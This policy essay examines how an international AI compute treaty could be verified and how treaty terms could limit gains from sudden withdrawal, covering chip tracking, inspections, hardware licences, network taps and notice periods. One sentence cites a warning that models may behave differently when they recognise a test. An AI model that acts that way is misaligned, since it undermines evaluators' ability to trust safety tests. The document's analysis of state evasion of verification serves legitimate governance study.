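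Chip records become less useful after the first sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates customs and shipping papers as a weak check because sellers can forge them and chips often pass through several resellers. About 1.1 million AI chips are attributed to China, but researchers have not traced them to a particular company. Beijing would also control the records of chips made in China.

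**Intelligence and whistleblowers.** An intercepted message or a worried engineer could reveal what the chips are computing, or that the leadership is planning to leave the agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that whistleblower programmes could work even if a government split a forbidden project among many small sites, a tactic that would defeat most other methods. Intelligence agencies already do this work, but no AI treaty yet protects whistleblowers.

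Nobody can count on such information arriving in the first week. It might come months before a reversal or, as with the Soviet weapons programme, years after a secret breach began. Governments also hesitate to publish intelligence that would expose its source, so they may be sure of a violation but unable to persuade others.

### Methods that need consent every day

**Inspectors.** At a declared site, inspectors count the chips, check a sample of serial numbers and compare both with the records. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as established and highly effective, though expensive. In the first week after a reversal, guards would turn the inspectors away. The refusal would be a clear warning, but the inspectors would learn nothing more.

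Inspectors can also be fooled while they still have access. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, a server manufacturer, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly filled a site with dummy servers bearing labels and serial-number stickers to replace machines they had already shipped. One allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors should therefore check that machines are both present and working.

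Live video would be cheaper than a visit. An auditor could tell staff to walk to a particular rack or hold up a code, which makes it harder to pass off an old recording as live. But software can now generate convincing video in real time, so Avellar and Grunewald rate remote inspections below visits.

**Requests to return chips.** Avellar and Grunewald also suggest choosing chips at random from a registry and giving their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby embassy or consulate. The short deadline leaves little time to bring a chip back from another country. If a tenth of a country's chips had disappeared, a request for 20 would include at least one missing chip about 88% of the time. If only 1% had disappeared, the chance would be 18%, so a small diversion could escape notice for a while.

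No export authority uses this method yet, and it would need a reliable registry. If the government reversed its commitment, the chips' owners would ignore the requests. The other parties would notice within two days, but they would not know where the chips were.

**Accounting for computing time.** A data centre with 1,000 H100 chips has 720,000 chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm that permitted jobs used 700,000 of them, the unexplained 20,000 are enough for about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 3% of the draft treaty's limit of 10^24. The inspectors can't tell what the chips did in those hours, but they can rule out a run above the limit that month.

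Confirming the permitted jobs is the difficult part. Inspectors could rerun some of them on a cluster that both sides trust, but nobody has built one for this purpose. They could also infer what chips are doing from power use and network traffic. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but only where the operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work, and Scher and Thiergart expect such methods to work poorly against a government.

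If the government reversed its commitment, it could disconnect the monitoring equipment on the first day. The records made before then would still show how much computing the site had not explained, but a gap in them would be as hard to fill as the one in Iran's centrifuge records.

**Testing models.** Inspectors could test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They would also have to confirm that the model they test matches the one in use. They could do this without copying the model by using a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed-off part of a chip where agreed software can run without the chip's owner seeing or changing it.

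Nvidia's H100 has a basic version, but Ansari reports that current designs don't yet work across the many chips needed to test a very large model. The tests themselves may be a bigger problem. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, warns that models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test.

A sound test result stays true after a government stops cooperating, unlike most other information from inside a data centre. The other parties would still know roughly what the last tested model could do, but not what the next one could do.

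### Methods that need consent at installation

**Location checks.** Many AI chips contain a secret key that can be used to verify their identity over a network. A server at a known location sends the chip a question and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A slower reply is less informative, because network delays could also explain it.

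Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have tried a simple version on H100 chips and that Nvidia is developing its own. The software would cost an estimated $1 million at most, and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. However, someone who extracted a chip's key could answer from anywhere, and a government could take over a server on its territory or route replies through faster cables than the system expects. The method also can't track chips in warehouses.

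If chips stopped replying in the first week after a reversal, the other parties would know which ones and where they had last been. They wouldn't know whether the owner had moved the chips or disconnected them from the network. Chips that kept replying from the approved building could still be training a forbidden model.

American export enforcement is the most likely source of a large trial. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require exported AI chips to have a way to reveal whether they had been diverted. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic inspections would satisfy the committee's version, so it might not lead to location checks. The American chip industry's association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia staff privately told Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors,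 that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

According to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), Congress had not passed the bill by early December, though the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had just endorsed a group of stricter chip measures. Even if the bill becomes law, it probably won't let anyone switch chips off remotely. Reuters reported that Foster once planned to require that unlicensed chips fail to start, but according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft bill prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process.

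*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a **sealed network tap** on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. For each message, the tap calculates a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the message but doesn't reveal its contents. The inspectors receive the hashes, and the data centre keeps the messages.

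The inspectors can later pick some hashes at random and require the data centre to send the matching messages to a secure facility, which checks them against the declared work. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 records would expose the misreporting about 96% of the time. The device also rewrites details such as the timing of messages, which an operator could otherwise use to smuggle out information.

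The taps are meant to stop anyone from secretly sending the results of a forbidden training run out by cable. They can't prevent the run itself, and guards or cameras would still have to stop people from physically removing the results. The design exists only on paper, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

After a reversal, the government could stop the flow of hashes by cutting the line. The inspectors would keep the old hashes, but these would be little use without the messages, which the government could delete. The taps are therefore much better at exposing a secret breach during the agreement than at revealing what happens after the agreement ends.

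**Limits on connections between chips.** Training a large model requires chips to exchange much more data than answering customers' questions does. Engineers could therefore connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast cables inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. But Ansari notes that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents at ordinary internet speeds. After a reversal, the government could also start replacing the slow cables as soon as the inspectors left.

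**Chips that need permission to keep working.** The most ambitious proposals would build the limit into the hardware. In a *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG, a second processor sits beside the AI chip inside a sealed case. It checks all data and instructions going in and out, and can count the chip's operations. If someone tries to open the case, the device erases its secret keys or permanently disables the chip.

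The second processor could just report what the chip had done, or it could also enforce a limit by requiring a *licence*, a digitally signed permission to perform a set number of operations. When the chip has used up its allowance, it stops until it receives a new licence. In one design, it instead slows to 1% of its normal speed until then.

Suppose each of 10,000 chips has a licence for 10^20 operations. At the chip speed used earlier, the allowance would last about three days, and all the chips together could perform 10^24 operations, which is the draft treaty's limit. If the government then broke with the agreement and the other parties stopped issuing licences, the chips would stop within the week. If the agreement relied on inspectors instead, the chips would keep running unwatched after the inspectors left.

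That protection would last only as long as the seal held, and the government would have the chips, skilled engineers and all the time it wanted to break it. Breaking a few devices wouldn't give it a large cluster, but Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *Part III* of a series on FlexHEGs that one compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model, which could then run on unprotected chips.

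These systems are also years away. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough chips have the feature, or five and a half to eight years in all. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, which would be much quicker. Chinese-made chips would also need the feature, or the limit would cover a shrinking share of China's computing.

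The parties would also have to decide who issues the licences. If the United States alone issued them, it could shut down Chinese banks and hospitals that relied on AI. Some proposals would require most or all of a group of governments to approve a licence. But if each government had a veto, one could withhold approval over Taiwan, much as China suspended its talks with the United States in 2022. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping a basic set of rules as a fallback when governments can't agree. That would protect ordinary services, but the fallback would still have to block large training runs.

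**Chips in other countries.** A government could also agree to keep its largest clusters in a third country. If it broke the agreement, the host could cut the clusters' power on the first day. This needs no new technology, and Chinese companies already rent computing power abroad. But the Chinese government hasn't agreed to give up large clusters at home, and it would be especially unlikely to send its army's chips overseas. The host might also side with the government that broke the agreement, or seize the chips for itself. And cutting the power wouldn't stop a model a company had already copied home.

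### Access that helps inspectors can also help an enemy

Suppose inspectors want to confirm that a data centre holds 5,000 chips and isn't training a forbidden model. On a visit they could also learn where its power comes from, which would help an enemy bomb or sabotage it. If they studied the software closely, they might learn training methods that took a company years to develop.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is so rare mainly because an agreement must allow enough access to expose cheating, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, and the two governments can't make a deal even if both would prefer one to an arms race.

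*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this idea to AI. It cites a related argument by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that inspectors need more access when a technology's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. AI chips are a clear case, so *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. But it argues that an agreement limited to superintelligence could work even if the balance between access and security were not ideal.

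Equal inspections might also reveal more new information about China than about the United States. Building permits, company announcements and press coverage already reveal a good deal about the largest American data centres. A government that normally keeps such facts secret would disclose more at each visit, and might see equal inspections as favouring the other side.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, note that whether states can reach an agreement may hinge on whether they can verify it. Their colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative say an ideal system would prove compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe. Engineers have proposed several ways to get closer to this:

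- Reveal only a narrow fact. A location check can show roughly where a chip is without showing what it is doing, and a hash doesn't reveal the message behind it.
- Do the sensitive work in a neutral place. A sealed facility could rerun a training job and tell inspectors only whether it matched the declaration, so nobody would hand over the model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work.
- Combine parts from both sides. A FlexHEG could contain two security processors, one made by each bloc, and lock itself if they disagreed. Each bloc could also build one of two protective cases, with one inside the other.

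Using parts from both sides would help because neither government could be sure that the other's equipment had no hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie note long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They also suggest testing random samples of finished devices. If a factory had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors who examined one in every thousand would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of them, though they would still have to recognise the flaw.

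Cankaya and colleagues' design doesn't need a jointly trusted processor. Their tap splits the light in the fibre that carries the hashes, so the data centre can see everything the inspectors receive. This is a good answer to the fear that a monitoring device will steal secrets, but it doesn't help with the fear that a visit will reveal where to bomb.

Rival governments have shared safety and verification technology before. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions, and that the two countries later jointly tried out ways of measuring nuclear tests. They consider research on AI verification one of the more suitable areas for cooperation between the United States and China.

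Governments may not want to pay for verification yet. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), states would be less willing to accept costly checks on AI than on nuclear weapons because AI security was a lower priority, but the difference would probably shrink if the dangers became more pressing.

### Chinese views on verification

Some Chinese experts want verification to come before political trust. Dong, an associate professor at Tsinghua University, argues that the usual plan of rebuilding trust before cooperating is backwards. Cold War rivals used seismic stations, satellites and inspections because they didn't trust each other. Dong wants independent experts to test a model for dangerous abilities before its release, and systems to keep tamper-evident records of what it does afterwards. Cryptography could let outsiders check some of these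 records without seeing the model's weights.

Dong also thinks that safety terms used by American companies and officials, such as "frontier threshold", have become a way to protect American firms and justify export controls. Beijing would therefore be unlikely to accept American tests run by American institutions, and Dong concludes that rivals must design the checks together. But Dong concedes that Washington has little reason to rely on a safety pledge that outsiders can't verify.

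This position is encouraging, but it isn't an offer from the Chinese government. Dong's proposals mostly concern how models behave, and a compute cap would require foreigners to check Chinese data centres as well. Beijing was wary of intrusive checks in the nuclear test ban talks.

The Chinese government also distrusts monitoring features in American chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had called for chip tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Even if it worked well, a system that American companies built to catch Chinese smugglers would be a poor starting point for a treaty unless Chinese engineers could examine and change it.

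### How each method would cope with the four kinds of failure

After a government abruptly reverses its position, the most useful methods keep the evidence, or the ability to stop the chips, outside the country. Several other methods are better at exposing a secret breach or a lapse in enforcement while the government still cooperates.

| Method | Abrupt reversal | Suspension | Secret breach | Lapse in enforcement |
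|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and heat images | Show large sites restarting | Keep working | May find large hidden sites | Miss most small clusters |
| Electricity records | Stop | May stop | The government could falsify them | Can point to suspicious sites |
| Chip sales records | Show how many foreign chips the state may have | Keep working for foreign chips | May show that chips are missing | May reveal undeclared buyers |
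| Intelligence and whistleblowers | May give early warning | May show what closed sites are doing | Often the best chance of discovery | Can help, but may overlook small firms |
| Inspectors and return requests | Raise an alarm, then stop | Raise an alarm, then stop | Work mainly at declared sites | Work well if the government helps |
| Accounting for computing time | Stops; earlier accounts remain | Usually stops | Can expose unexplained work at declared sites | Works well at declared sites |
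| Model tests | Show what the last tested model could do | The same | Miss models the government hides | Can catch dangerous models that firms submit |
| Location checks | Show which chips stop replying | Work while chips stay connected | Can reveal moved chips, unless someone fakes the replies | Can reveal smuggling |
| Sealed network taps | Stop when someone cuts the line | Probably stop | Can expose undeclared traffic | Can expose undeclared traffic |
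| Slow connections between chips | Last until someone rewires the site | Need inspectors to check them | Make secret training harder | Make illegal training harder |
| Renewable licences | Stop the chips, unless someone breaks the seal | Stop the chips if others withhold renewal | Block large runs on protected chips only | Block large runs on protected chips only |
| Chips in other countries | The host can cut the power | The host can keep watching | The host may notice | The host may notice |

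## Treaty terms that reduce what a sudden exit can gain

Most ways of monitoring an AI agreement stop working, or reveal much less, once a government turns against the agreement. What that government gains by leaving then depends on how much it can do before the other parties respond, and negotiators can influence that in advance.

A government has reason to stay in an agreement as long as it would lose more than it gained by leaving. Suppose a government values leaving at 10 points and counts the foreign sanctions that would follow as a loss of 15, so it stays. Then a new leader takes over and cares half as much about trade, so the same sanctions count for only 7.5 points and the government leaves. If the treaty's terms had cut the gain from leaving to 5 points, even the new leader would have had reason to stay.

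Treaty terms that reduce what a government gains by leaving are more durable than threats of punishment. If a country's chips are held abroad, a leader who suddenly stops fearing sanctions can't bring them home overnight. These terms can still fail if a leader starts to value that gain much more highly.

### When breaking an agreement looks worthwhile

Aarne and Petrie apply this reasoning to an AI race between two powers. They give the continuing agreement a value of 1. Neither side gains by breaking it first if:

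*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1

Here *W* is the value of winning the race, *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and *p* is the first defector's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Losing the race and catastrophe both have a value of zero.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a government should stay in the treaty unless defecting first would give it at least a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think good monitoring could keep the chance of winning below that. The other side would drop its restrictions as soon as it detected the violation, so if detection were very fast, the two sides would start the race almost level. Monitoring would then make defection less rewarding, even if nobody punished it.

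The result depends heavily on what the leader believes. A leader who saw no danger of catastrophe would defect for a 67% chance of winning. One who also valued winning at 2 would defect for any chance above 50%, so any head start would be enough. A leader who valued winning at 3 would race even from a level start, unless the terms left the defector well behind its rival. A commentary in War on the Rocks gives a reason to worry that leaders might value winning this highly. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, but an AI race that might produce a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable reason for restraint.

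The model also makes agreements look slightly better than they should, because it treats losing the race as no better than catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3, the 74% threshold would fall to 68%.

### How much time the other parties would have

Suppose a country has 100,000 AI chips, each running at the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations a second (40% of its 10^15 capacity). If the government breaks with the treaty and starts a banned training run of 10^26 operations, the run takes about 29 days.

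The other parties need 14 days to detect the run and another 60 to respond effectively, for example by restarting their own programmes. Their response therefore takes 74 days, which is 45 days too long. But if three quarters of the chips were in countries that would switch them off at once, the government would have only 25,000 left.

| Size of banned run | Chips the government can use | Time to finish | Position of the other parties after 74 days |
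|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 100,000 | 29 days | 45 days late |
| 10^26 operations | 25,000 | 116 days | 42 days to spare |
| 10^27 operations | 100,000 | 289 days | 215 days to spare |
| 10^27 operations | 25,000 | 1,157 days | Almost 3 years to spare |

For the smaller run, the other parties would respond just in time if the government kept about 39,000 chips at home. If it kept all 100,000 there, a response within 15 days of detection would also be in time.

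None of this would protect the 10^24 limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The 100,000 chips would exceed it in seven hours, and 25,000 in little more than a day. But a government would gain little from a run of that size, since DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing. Negotiators would do better to design the terms around the smallest run that could change the balance of power.

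That run will need less computing for the same model as training methods improve. If the amount needed falls to a third, the 25,000 chips would finish in 39 days and the other parties would be 35 days late.

### Why the warning time shrinks

More chips, like better methods, shorten the time a country would need to catch up after leaving a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both pause their work on stronger AI but continue to install chips. If the follower secretly restarted at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. It would take longer than six months because much of the follower's earlier progress came from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. After a year of compliance by both sides, the follower would need only 8.6 months, and after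 two years 5.7, even though the gap between their models would look the same throughout.

A fixed deadline for detecting violations could therefore become useless. Suppose the treaty requires inspectors to find any secret programme within a year of its start, and the follower starts one in month 12. Inspectors who found it ten months later would have met the deadline, but the follower would have caught up more than a month before the discovery.

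In Gan's main example, both countries have reason to keep paying for enough monitoring until about month 19 of the pause. That period ends at month 11 if restarting the leader's programme takes two months, and at about month 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Gan chose the values of winning, losing and cooperating for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. But the general result that a growing stock of chips leaves less time to respond, unless something else improves, seems sound.

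A follower also catches up sooner when the rivals are more equal. One that was six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. If China closed the gap in chips, an agreement with it would need faster monitoring, even if its intentions hadn't changed.

Scher and colleagues considered stopping chip production or destroying existing chips, which would lengthen breakout time. They decided that the extra time wasn't clearly worth it, because inspectors could track the chips instead. That is reasonable while inspections continue, but if a government suddenly left the treaty, every chip it had added while the treaty was in force would help it.

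### Notice periods

Almost every arms control treaty lets a party leave, usually after a notice period. Finke surveyed agreements on weapons, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that set out specific conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. The agreements mostly regulate what happens when one state wants to leave early.

| Treaty | Notice required | Use so far |
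|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea, disputed |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | None |
| New START | 3 months | None; Russia suspended instead |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | United States, 2002 |
| Paris Agreement | 12 months, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |
| Montreal Protocol | 12 months, after the first 4 years | None |
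| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months, longer if the state is at war | None |
| Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | 2 years, after a minimum term | Japan, in 1934 |

Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an AI treaty. The recommendation is based on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty was far behind but has just obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit, and now has to build a data centre to house them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned time for a gigawatt site is 12 months. A party to the treaty that gave notice when it saw construction start could therefore be free to respond by the time the site was ready. Four months would be fairly short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

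Finke's four-month notice period protects a departing party from being bound for too long, while the 12 months in the draft by Scher and colleagues protect the parties that stay. In the example above, either period would be long enough if the departing government respected the limit until its notice ran out, because the others need only 74 days.

Neither a three-month nor a two-year notice period gives other countries extra time if the exiting government ignores it. North Korea gave one day's notice in 2003, and Russia gave none when it suspended New START. A government that announced its exit and started the banned training run the same day would finish in 29 days under either notice period.

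The clause would still settle who was in the wrong. *Exiting Custom* (Helfer, 2010) notes that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before its withdrawal took effect. The other parties could therefore treat the run as a breach rather than the lawful act of a former member, which might help them agree on sanctions. But the new leader may not care about sanctions.

A strict exit clause can encourage a government to leave without notice. Under the draft treaty, a state that gave proper notice would have to surrender its large clusters and could still face force afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. Even a leader who had no wish to race, and was leaving over a dispute about inspections, might prefer to leave without notice and keep the chips. Negotiators could reduce this temptation by letting a state that gives proper notice keep chips for ordinary services under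 inspection, and by reserving the harshest consequences for a state that doesn't.

### Fixed terms with renewal

A leader who dislikes a treaty with an end date can wait for it to expire instead of breaking it. Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out what progress in safety would justify raising the limit on training. If the parties couldn't agree on the organisation's proposals after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

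An end date frees every party on the same day, so no one gets a head start by leaving first. It also makes sense when nobody can predict how a technology will develop. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* tested this on a random sample of agreements and found that states were more likely to set a fixed duration when they faced more uncertainty.

The main drawback of an expiry date is that companies could prepare for it. Finke expects developers to do so if they are confident the treaty will lapse, and expects the treaty's opponents to concentrate their lobbying on the renewal. A government might stockpile chips and test its software so that it could start a huge training run as soon as the treaty expired. The treaty might also lapse even if one side was willing to keep its limits, as New START did.

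In Gan's example, cooperation can be sustained for less than three years, even if monitoring costs half as much. A five-year treaty would probably also need a limit on chip stocks, or detection deadlines that became stricter each year.

### Chips divided between countries

Keeping chips abroad provides most of the protection in the example, and that protection doesn't depend on the leader's opinion of sanctions. But if the treaty required three quarters of a country's chips to be abroad, and the country's total then doubled to 200,000, it would have 50,000 at home. Those chips would finish the run in 58 days, 16 days before the others could respond. A limit on the number of chips at home would work better than a percentage, provided the parties lowered it as chips and training methods improved.

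The host countries would also have to act immediately. Each day of work by the 75,000 chips abroad would advance the run as much as three days of work by the 25,000 at home. If the hosts waited three weeks to cut the power, the run would be almost three quarters finished. The treaty should therefore let a host act without a vote by all the parties, although a nervous host might then shut down hospitals and banks over a false alarm.

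The United States would have to accept the same rule, and it has many more chips to move. American companies would object to the cost, and American generals would object to relying on data centers abroad. A narrower version could cover only the clusters suited to large training runs and leave smaller ones at home for ordinary services. But a government might then try to connect the small clusters, so inspectors would have to check the links between them.

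### Shared control of chip permissions

The parties could instead leave the chips in place and share control over whether they can run. Scher and colleagues mention two ways to do this. Each country could install a switch that could permanently disable the other's clusters, or new chips could require regular approval from several governments to keep running.

The length of each permission matters as much as who grants it. If a permission let the chips run for 30 days, a government that left the day after renewal could finish the 29-day run before the chips stopped. With seven-day permissions, it would finish less than a quarter of the run.

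The most serious objection is still coercion, since a government could threaten to stop another's chips to win an unrelated dispute. Changing the number of signatures needed for renewal moves this problem around but doesn't remove it. With three parties, the choices would be:

| Signatures needed | Could a government that leaves keep its chips running? | Could others shut down a government that complies? |
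|---|---|---|
| One | Yes, by signing for itself | No |
| Two | Only with an ally | Yes, if the other two agree |
| Three | No | Yes, any one of them could |

Aarne and Petrie point out a worse possibility, that a government might secretly find a way around the controls on its own chips and then refuse to renew everyone else's. It would then have the only working chips, so a term meant to reduce the gain from leaving would greatly increase it.

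This is one reason Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that relies on monitoring would probably be more stable than one in which the chips enforce the rules. Under monitoring alone, the victims of a violation could use their own chips freely the same day, while under chip enforcement they might first have to find their own way around the locks. But monitoring alone leaves every party with large clusters ready to race, so one violation could make the agreement collapse suddenly. Aarne and Petrie say enforcement by the chips would be safer if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, which they thought implausible in 2025.

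As a compromise, a treaty could require joint permission only for chips that companies use for AI research and development, and let the chips that run existing services work without it. A refusal would then delay new models but wouldn't shut down a country's banks. This smaller threat would be easier to accept, though the service chips would need limits to stop a government from using them for training.

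### Benefits paid in stages

Governments could also reward compliance in stages, so that a state leaving the treaty would always lose the rewards it had not yet received. The United States already delivers chips to the Gulf this way.

But chips are an awkward reward, because the state keeps them when it leaves. Suppose the treaty promised a country with no chips 100,000 of them over four years, in 16 equal deliveries. The seventh delivery, before the end of the second year, would take the country past the 39,000 chips that the others could tolerate in the example. From then on, each delivery would make breaking the treaty more attractive.

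Rented computing power would be safer, since the supplier could cut it off at once. The same is true of online access to another country's models, and of fuel or electricity. Once cut off, these benefits would add little to what the state could do alone.

Like sanctions, payments that can be stopped discourage an exit only if the leader fears the loss. Stopping them can also lead to a quarrel over who broke the agreement first, as happened when oil deliveries to North Korea stopped. An agreement should probably state exactly what evidence would justify stopping a payment and who would judge it.

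### Agreed responses to suspension

Responding faster to a violation has the same effect as slowing the violator down. Governments lose much of their response time deciding whether a violation is real and what to do about it, and they could agree on some of this when they sign the treaty.

The draft treaty requires a government accused of a violation to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the maximum the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the treaty's council then found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the parties could sabotage, seize or bomb the chips.

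A threat to bomb China or the United States is hard to believe. The draft cites attacks on Iraq and Iran as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons. A leader who thought the other countries were bluffing would ignore this clause along with the rest.

Resuming one's own programme is a more believable response, but Gan shows that the threat works only if the country that finds a violation would prefer a dangerous race to letting its rival get ahead. In one version of Gan's model, a race from the start of the pause would end in catastrophe 80% of the time. The leader would then rather keep waiting, so its threat to restart would not deter a violation. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. Governments that signed a treaty because they were terrified of AI might therefore be the least able to enforce it by threatening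 a race.

Suspension needs its own rule because it lets a government escape inspections while claiming that it hasn't left the treaty. The treaty could provide that if a party refused inspectors for more than, say, seven days, the countries hosting its chips abroad would switch them off and the other parties could suspend the same duties. The other parties would see a refusal immediately, so they wouldn't have to spend 14 days looking for a training run. They could also undo these steps when the inspectors returned, which would make them more willing to act on incomplete evidence.

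An automatic response would sometimes punish a government that had done nothing wrong, for example if a pandemic paused inspections, as happened under New START. The rule should allow such pauses only with the other side's consent and an end date.

### Getting governments to accept the terms

Many of these terms could stop governments from joining a treaty because they make it harder to leave. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes the theory that an exit clause works as insurance. A state can risk joining because it knows it can leave if the others do, or if circumstances change. A long notice period may also attract members, because it protects them from a partner suddenly leaving to gain an advantage.

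Finke agrees that states are more likely to violate a treaty they cannot plausibly leave, but would still omit the withdrawal clause if no country outside the treaty could develop frontier AI. Finke cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That precedent seems weak, because the naval treaty let states leave after a minimum term, and Japan did. It better supports barring withdrawal for a few years than barring it permanently.

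An easy exit may also attract governments that already expect to leave. Such a government will care most about the exit clause, but other members can't distinguish it from one that is only being cautious. Limits on chips at home would help, because a government that planned to break out would lose much more by accepting them than one that planned to stay.

Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that arms control becomes more likely when a country's domestic politics are in flux, for example because of a new leader or public unrest. A government that is sure its rival would cheat won't sign anything. Political upheaval in the rival country makes the government less sure, so an agreement becomes worth trying, but only with intrusive monitoring in case the rival hasn't changed. Vaynman calls this "risking". Governments that used to trust each other respond to the same uncertainty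 by "hedging", which means writing down what they had left informal and adding light monitoring.

The main example of risking is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. That September, President Reagan's advisers argued about how much verification to demand, unsure whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Soviet advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and wondering what it meant. The two countries signed in December, and Vaynman thinks both sides' doubts probably made the agreement possible.

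The theory explains why governments sign and ask for monitoring, but not whether they will comply for long. The 1987 INF Treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of violating it. Still, the theory suggests that a succession in Beijing or an election in Washington could be an opportunity as well as a danger. Each government would be unsure of the other and might accept inspections it had previously refused. Such a transition would also be a good time to agree on limits for chips at home, before either leader had settled on a policy that conflicted with them.
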